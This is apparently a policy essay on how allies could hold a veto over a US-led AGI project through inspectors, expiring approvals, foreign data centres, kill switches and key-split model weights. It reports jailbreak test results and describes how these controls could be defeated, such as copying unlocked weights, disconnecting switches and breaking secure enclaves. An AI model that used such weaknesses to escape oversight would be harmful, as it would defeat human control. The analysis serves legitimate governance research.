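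Judges on Germany's constitutional court serve a single 12-year term and need a two-thirds majority in one of the country's legislative chambers to be elected. Governments usually need some opposition votes to reach that majority, which makes it hard to appoint a loyalist. The requirement can also delay appointments. In July 2025 the Bundestag postponed the election of three judges because the governing parties could not agree on one of them.

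The Council of Europe records that six judges of the European Court of Human Rights reached the end of their terms in 2022, and that five of the elections to replace them were late. The court keeps working because judges stay until their successors arrive. An AI inspectorate would need the same rule, because a government that disliked inspection could otherwise leave its seat empty indefinitely.

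A nine-year term may be too long, because the project's greatest dangers could come early, and the inspectors' technical knowledge might also go out of date quickly in that period. With a single term of five or six years, they still wouldn't have to seek reappointment. The Strasbourg court asked for 12-year terms to make its work more consistent, but the Council of Europe found no convincing reason to change the length, partly because a longer term might put off good candidates.

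Jobs after office are harder to control. The Council of Europe notes that many judges do not retire when they leave office, which can raise doubts about their independence towards the end of their terms. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why an open job offer can corrupt officials more effectively than a secret bribe. A company cannot promise a regulator a job in an enforceable contract, but when it publicly hires a former regulator who was helpful, the next regulator can see that helping the company can lead to a job. Monitoring these hires more closely would not solve the problem, because the company wants everyone to see whom it hires.

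A treaty could ban inspectors from working for the project, its contractors or the American government for five years after they leave. Most people who understand advanced AI work for the companies that build it, so the ban would deter many of the best candidates unless the project paid them to wait. Paying 50 former inspectors $1 million a year each for five years would cost $250 million, or 0.05 percent of one year's payout in the earlier illustration.

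Some former inspectors would need protection as well as money. Of 20 former Strasbourg judges who answered a questionnaire, three said they had suffered for their work on the court. They mentioned anonymous threats, special investigations and criminal proceedings against relatives. Twenty volunteers are too few to show how common this is, but reprisals at home could deter an inspector even if Washington had never contacted them.

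Inspectors also need their own technical staff. Otherwise they would depend on the project's engineers to explain what they saw, much as Europol relied on the US Treasury's account of which data had proved useful. They need a right to publish that no later agreement can take away. A treaty could require them to announce within 30 days of an inspection, without giving secret details, whether they had seen everything they asked for and whether the system had passed. An American refusal to show them something would then become public, even if nobody could say what it was.

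A second body should check the inspectors, as the supervisory panel did at Europol. For an AI project, a small team reporting to the partners' parliaments could repeat a random sample of the inspections and publish how often it disagreed with the inspectors' findings.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government already employs experts to test American AI. It set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, inside its technology ministry, and hired several senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities and failures of control, sometimes before their release.

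The institute does publish findings that embarrass the companies. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024) reported that all the models the institute had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). Some gave harmful answers even when nobody was trying to get round the safeguards. The institute did not name the models, which spared their makers some of the embarrassment. That November, the institute and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. The testers routinely got round its built-in safeguards.

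This work required specialists who knew how to attack a model's safeguards, so a purely political board could not have done it. But the institute checks companies rather than the American government, and it depends on those companies to grant access voluntarily. Several leading companies promised early access at Britain's AI summit in November 2023, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet provided it. This dependence gives the institute a reason to avoid offending the companies, though it was willing to name Anthropic's model in November 2024.

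The institute is not independent of ministers either. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the ministry announced an agreement to explore using Anthropic's AI in British public services. A body with a fixed budget, a director ministers could not dismiss and a legal right of access would be better placed to investigate the White House. No one has yet seen how the institute would handle a finding that an American president wanted to keep secret.

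### Who would enforce a refusal?

The main objection to independent overseers is that they may be too weak to enforce a refusal. Democratic Audit's *International election observers* (2017) recounts that after OSCE observers criticised Turkey's constitutional referendum in 2017, President Erdoğan said that his country did not care about the opinions of "Hans" or "George". The result stood, and it greatly increased his powers. An inspector can respond to such contempt only by writing another report, because inspectors lack a prime minister's power to recall an ambassador or stop an export.

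The inspectors in Iraq faced the same problem. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the UN's nuclear agency, told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, asked for several more months of inspections. Neither man gave in to American pressure, but the invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei spoke. Both men were later proved largely right about the weapons.

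Independent officials also need governments to protect them from dismissal. In 2002 the United States accused José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the international body that inspects chemical weapons, of mismanagement. Bustani said his real offence was trying to bring Iraq into the inspection system. That April the member states removed him mid-term, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the following year and awarded him compensation, but he had already been replaced. When Washington later tried to deny Mohamed ElBaradei a third term as head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, almost no other government joined the campaign, and the agency's board reappointed him in 2005. The outcomes differed mostly because more governments were willing to defend ElBaradei.

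Independent inspectors could still make it easier for governments to refuse. The undecided members of the Security Council could cite Blix's and ElBaradei's reports when they asked for more time, so they did not have to accuse the United States, on their own authority, of lying. A Dutch or Korean minister could similarly cite a public finding that an AI system put one person's orders above the law. To approve the system, the minister would have to overrule the inspectors in front of voters at home.

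## Can default rules and technical controls protect a veto?

A veto helps only if the allies still hold it when someone tries to misuse the AI. In MacAskill's plan, they would have the most to offer the United States before the project builds AGI, and perhaps very little afterwards. This creates what economists call a commitment problem, because an American government could promise the allies a veto while it needs them and break the promise later, much as it pressed Britain to give up the atomic veto in 1948.

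### How the partners lose their leverage

Before anyone signs a treaty, the United States wants the allies' money, researchers and chipmaking equipment. Forethought says that if Washington went ahead alone, the allies could threaten to withhold chips and the machines that make them, or to sell them to China. They could also threaten to bar their citizens from American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival system together.

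Once the project starts, the allies pay their share and deliver equipment, and they cannot easily take any of it back. When the project reaches AGI, the AI can do the work of foreign researchers, and its profits can replace foreign investment. Dutch machines and Korean memory chips would stay valuable for longer, because even very capable AI would need time to build factories.

Suppose Washington would accept a six-month delay to the project to get rid of the veto. If a walkout by all eight allies would delay the project by two years before AGI but by only two months afterwards, Washington would keep the bargain until AGI arrived and could break it soon after.

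MacAskill's draft treaty makes this timing worse. It is an interim agreement, and the members must settle permanent terms within five years of reaching AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. The allies would therefore negotiate their permanent rights when they had least to bargain with. Forethought has a good reason to keep the first treaty temporary: it avoids locking in major decisions too early. But the draft does not specify what happens if the talks fail. A safer version would keep the allies' voting rights in force until every founding member had agreed to replace them.

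Forethought also suggests that the allies' threats don't need to be very credible, since the plan asks little of the United States. Such threats may be enough to get a treaty signed, but they give the United States no reason to honour it later. The allies would do better to hand over equipment and money in stages, and to keep control of the spare parts and servicing that chipmaking machines need. This would slow their loss of leverage but not prevent it.

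### When a fine stands unless a majority stops it

A treaty can also make it easier for overseers to refuse by changing its default rule, which determines what happens if they do nothing or cannot agree. The EU tried this with its limits on government borrowing.

EU countries promise to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of GDP, and finance ministers can fine a euro country that ignores instructions to cut its deficit. Under the original rules, a majority of ministers had to vote for each step towards a fine. In November 2003 the Commission asked them to act against France and Germany, but the proposals fell short of the required majority. The European Court of Justice held in Case C-27/04 (2004) that this failure was not a decision, so the Commission could not challenge it. The court did annul a separate text in which the ministers had suspended both cases. Seng and Biesenbender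 (2012) found that countries routinely broke the limits between 1999 and 2010 and that ministers never enforced real sanctions.

In December 2011 the EU introduced reverse majority voting. If ministers find that a euro country has done too little about its excessive deficit, the Commission must make a recommendation on a fine. Under *Sanctions in the Corrective Part of the Stability and Growth Pact*, the fine then stands unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. The Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure* defines a qualified majority as 55 percent of the voting countries, representing 65 percent of their population. Governments that wanted to protect a country could previously block a fine by abstaining, but now they need a qualified majority to vote against it. Seng and Biesenbender expected the change to make the rules work better.

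Fifteen years later, the EU has still not fined anyone for an excessive deficit, according to Димитрова and Богдански, in *Ще бъде ли глобена България заради свръхдефицита?* The Commission, which has to propose the fines, mostly avoided doing so. Sacher (2021), in *Avoiding the Inappropriate*, used documents and 22 interviews with officials to reconstruct the cases that came closest:

- **Belgium, 2013.** Ministers confirmed that Belgium had done too little, but the Commission never recommended a fine. Its lawyers doubted that it could apply the new rules to budgets from before they took effect.
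- **France, 2015.** One method of calculation showed that France had complied and another that it had fallen short by 0.2 percent of GDP. The Commission gave France two more years, although about half a dozen commissioners wanted to find against it. Asked why France had escaped, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, replied, "because it is France".
- **Spain and Portugal, 2016.** The figures were clear and ministers found against both countries, but the Commission recommended cancelling the fines.

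In the last case, the default rule protected the offenders. The Portugal News reported that the cancellation took effect automatically because no qualified majority opposed the Commission within ten days.

Sacher concludes that most of the officials in charge thought fines were the wrong response. They expected a fine to hurt a weak economy and be hard to explain to the public, and they valued cooperation with governments that seemed to be trying. Euronews' *European Commission lets Spain and Portugal off the hook* (2016) reports that Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner responsible, said even symbolic sanctions were not the answer when people were questioning the EU itself. The threat of sanctions may still have had some effect. Italy's government openly rejected the rules in 2018 but became more cooperative while the Commission was considering sanctions.

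The Commission has just recommended its first fine in ten years, against Bulgaria. Fakti.bg's *EC recommends a fine for Bulgaria over excessive deficit* reports that Bulgarian spending grew by more than 10 percent this year, against a recommended limit of 4.2 percent. Finance ministers are due to decide on 11 December, according to BNT's *European Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance*. The fine would be about €25 million, or 0.02 percent of GDP, a tenth of the rate in the 2011 rules. A small penalty may be easier to propose. Bulgaria is also much easier to punish than France. Bulgaria's prime minister complains in The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC's proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026) that other countries are failing to cut their deficits too.

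Reverse voting therefore moved the decision from the ministers to the Commission, which had its own reasons to be lenient. An AI treaty with the same rule would depend on whether the body responsible for accusing the United States was willing to do so.

### Would frightened partners simply renew?

If permission expires on a fixed date, members can stop the work without accusing anyone. Each approval to train a model or use it for a particular purpose could end after three months unless six of the nine founding members renewed it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests something similar for a purely American project. Its developers would have to show at fixed checkpoints that going further was safe, and a board with powers granted by Congress would approve or reject key steps.

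MacAskill's rules already block a new release that gets too few votes. They offer less protection when a president misuses a system that the members have approved, because the United States could block enforcement. If approvals expired unless renewed, four allies could end one by not voting. A nervous government might find this easier than an open refusal, since it could ask for more documents or wait for its parliament. Washington would still know which allies had not voted, but would find it harder to treat a delay as a hostile act.

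The record of temporary laws suggests that frightened legislators usually renew them. After bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham in November 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days. The powers needed regular renewal, and Parliament kept them in one form or another until a permanent law replaced them in 2001. The US Congress kept extending a section of the Patriot Act that the government was secretly using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the collection in 2013. When the section next expired, in June 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly and then passed a law to end the bulk collection. The deadline mattered once legislators knew what they were renewing. The partners in an AI project would need inspectors to give them that information.

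Expiry dates also make it harder for a president to choose the best moment to ask. In the earlier illustration with eight allies, the chance that at least five would agree was 94 percent during a shared emergency and about 0.2 percent in normal times. A president who needed a year to seize power would need one approval and three quarterly renewals. If the allies decided afresh each time, the president would win all four votes about 79 percent of the time in an emergency that lasted all year. If the emergency ended after five months, the third vote, at six months, would almost certainly fail. The president would therefore have a reason to prolong the emergency.

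The partners would also renew more readily if a lapse shut down their hospitals and tax offices. The treaty could avoid this by having a lapse remove only the newest permission and return the project to the last version and uses the members had approved.

Finally, the default has to be hard to change. The EU froze about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets under sanctions that expired every six months unless all its members renewed them. In December 2025, the other governments feared a Hungarian veto and used an emergency clause to freeze the assets indefinitely by majority vote. Under MacAskill's draft, the United States might be able to amend the treaty alone.

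### Data centres in several countries

A president willing to break the law could ignore an expired permission, so MacAskill's plan adds physical controls. The simplest is to put half of the computing power outside the United States, so that a president could not take over the whole project overnight. This needs no new technology, because a host government can send police to a data centre or cut off its electricity. Each host could act alone. But the American half would probably be enough to run many copies of an existing model, even if training the next one took longer.

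Between 1959 and 1963, Britain had a similar power over the 60 Thor missiles with American warheads on its soil. A British and an American officer each had to turn a key before a launch, so Britain could stop a launch from its own territory, but it had no such control over missiles based in the United States.

A host government would also need control over the people who run the data centre. If American contractors could log in from Virginia and copy the model, the building's location would offer little protection. Even with that control, a captured host government would leave the machines running.

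### Kill switches

MacAskill does not specify how many leaders must act together to use the kill switches. If one is enough, misuse can continue only if all eight allies go along with it, but any one leader could also hold the project hostage, as Yoon might have done. If four must act together, no single leader can do this, but a president needs to win over only five allies to block the kill switches.

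The switches would be hardest to protect in the United States, where the government controls the buildings, cables and power supply. Staff there could disconnect a switch that waits for a signal from abroad. Chips that stop working unless enough members keep renewing their permission would be safer. The allies could then stop the machines by not renewing permission, and no leader would have to order a shutdown.

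Nobody has yet built this to the standard the project would need. Belfield lists control by several parties and remote enforcement among the features governments could require in advanced chips, but warns that they take time to develop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces agreed rules. That processor could also help show the partners that the system in use was the one they had approved, a kind of proof Europol lacked for the Treasury's requests. According to the paper, several technical problems remain, and early versions may have to compromise on security.

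Many commercial processors have secure areas meant to protect data even from the machine's owner. But in October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat this protection on current server processors. The American government would have unlimited physical access to half of the project's machines.

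### Dividing the model's weights

MacAskill's third safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights so that six of the nine founding members must agree to unlock them. The mathematics for this is reliable. In 1979, the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for dividing a secret key.

In the simplest version of the method, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member receives a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. Any two points fix the line and therefore the secret. To require six members, the method uses a curve that takes six points to fix (a polynomial of degree five). Any six of the nine members can then work out the key, while five learn nothing about it. The organisation that manages the internet's address system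 has split a backup key this way since 2010 among seven volunteers, any five of whom can recover it.

This would protect a stored model well. If the United States seized the encrypted file, it would still need five allies to open it. But the project has to unlock a model to use it in the ordinary way, and someone in the data centre could then copy the weights. After that, the allies' parts of the key would be useless.

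*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a possible solution to this problem, in which several participants train and run a model together and none ever holds all of it. The parts keep changing, so pieces collected at different times do not fit together. The method assumes that most participants are honest and that the work needs far more computing power than any one of them can provide. The second assumption may not hold here, because the United States would have half of the project's computing power.

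Distance would also slow the model down. A signal takes about 60 milliseconds to travel by cable from Virginia to the Netherlands and back, so a model divided between the two could produce at most about 16 words or parts of words a second in each conversation. It could still handle many conversations at once.

An ally that held only a small part of the model would have little protection for its veto. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, and that researchers do not yet understand how much harder this becomes as the hidden portion grows. Storing a model in more places also makes it harder to guard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the weights in a few places, under security that other parties can verify, and says that protection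 against the most capable states could take many years to achieve.

### Who should hold the keys?

These controls can physically enforce a refusal, but they would not stop misuse if frightened leaders used their keys to approve it. Five captured allies could unlock the weights for a president, or keep sending the chips permission to run.

Each country could reduce this risk by dividing its own key. Unlocking a model might require two of three holders, such as the prime minister, a senior judge and a parliamentary committee with members from the opposition. Under such a rule, Churchill could not have given Britain's consent almost alone, as he did in 1945. The independent inspectors could hold another key, which they would use only after a system had passed their tests. But every extra holder is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe or rob.

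### Paying partners whatever they decide

Leaders would find it easier to withhold their keys if doing so cost their countries nothing. The project could pay each partner's benefits in advance, but the United States would worry that a partner might take the money and then obstruct everything. A better compromise would be for the project to pay the money into a trust each year. Independent trustees would release it on fixed dates, however the partners voted, and withhold it only if a court found that a partner had broken the treaty.

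The United States and Iran made a similar arrangement in 1981, after the hostage crisis. They put $1 billion of Iranian money into an account at a Dutch bank to pay Americans who won claims against Iran before a tribunal in The Hague. The account paid claimants for many years, although the two governments had no diplomatic relations. Iran had promised to refill the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million, but from late 1992 it failed to do so. An AI trust should therefore hold several years of payments from the start.

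A trust is less useful for AI services. Partners could keep copies of models they had already approved, but these would soon be out of date, and the extra copies would make the models easier to steal. MacAskill's draft also makes the right to buy advanced chips a benefit of membership, so a government that left in protest could lose its supply. The treaty could let departing members keep buying chips for several years.

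Defence and trade would be covered by separate treaties, so that a dispute over AI gave no legal ground for ending either. American law can strengthen this separation. Since December 2023, it has barred a president from leaving NATO without the support of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. But a president could still move troops out of Germany or hint that the United States would not fight, and Trump's tariff threats over Greenland show that a president can link two subjects even when no treaty does. Separate agreements are most likely to survive when Americans also want to keep them, as exporters did with Chile's trade agreement after the Iraq dispute.

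### What Americans could reasonably object to

American officials would have serious reasons to refuse much of this. Forethought itself lists weaker information security as a drawback of involving more countries. Every extra data centre and key holder would give foreign spies another target, and a country that stole enough kill-switch keys could shut down American AI at the start of a war. Forethought answers that the project could limit its membership, require government-level security, and give founding members encrypted pieces of the weights instead of sharing everything, as Intelsat did with its technical information. These measures would make theft harder, but if the chips needed regular permission from abroad, an enemy could stop them by blocking the signals.

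Waiting for the allies' approval could also slow the project. If it released six models a year and each waited 30 days, it could lose almost half the year. Forethought accepts that a more bureaucratic project might fall behind its competitors, or make mistakes that let AI escape human control. It also expects that pooling resources could give the project a larger lead and so more time to be careful. The allies could save time by reviewing each model while engineers were still testing it. The treaty could also let the United States use approved models for military defence for a few days after a permission expired. That exception would have to exclude any use against people in the United States, because a coup might take only a few days.

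An ally could also use its veto for blackmail, much as Hungary repeatedly used its votes in the EU to win concessions on other matters. Requiring several allies to act together would reduce this risk, as would letting them block new uses but not shut down existing services. Many Americans would still object that they elected their president, not the Dutch prime minister. A short list of prohibited uses would partly answer this objection, because the allies could then block only what the United States had already agreed never to do.

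Washington might accept foreign keys more readily if they worked only on computers abroad. It accepted a British key to the Thor missiles in Britain while keeping sole command of the weapons at home. But a similar arrangement for AI would leave half of the project's computing power under sole American control, which might be enough for a president planning a coup.
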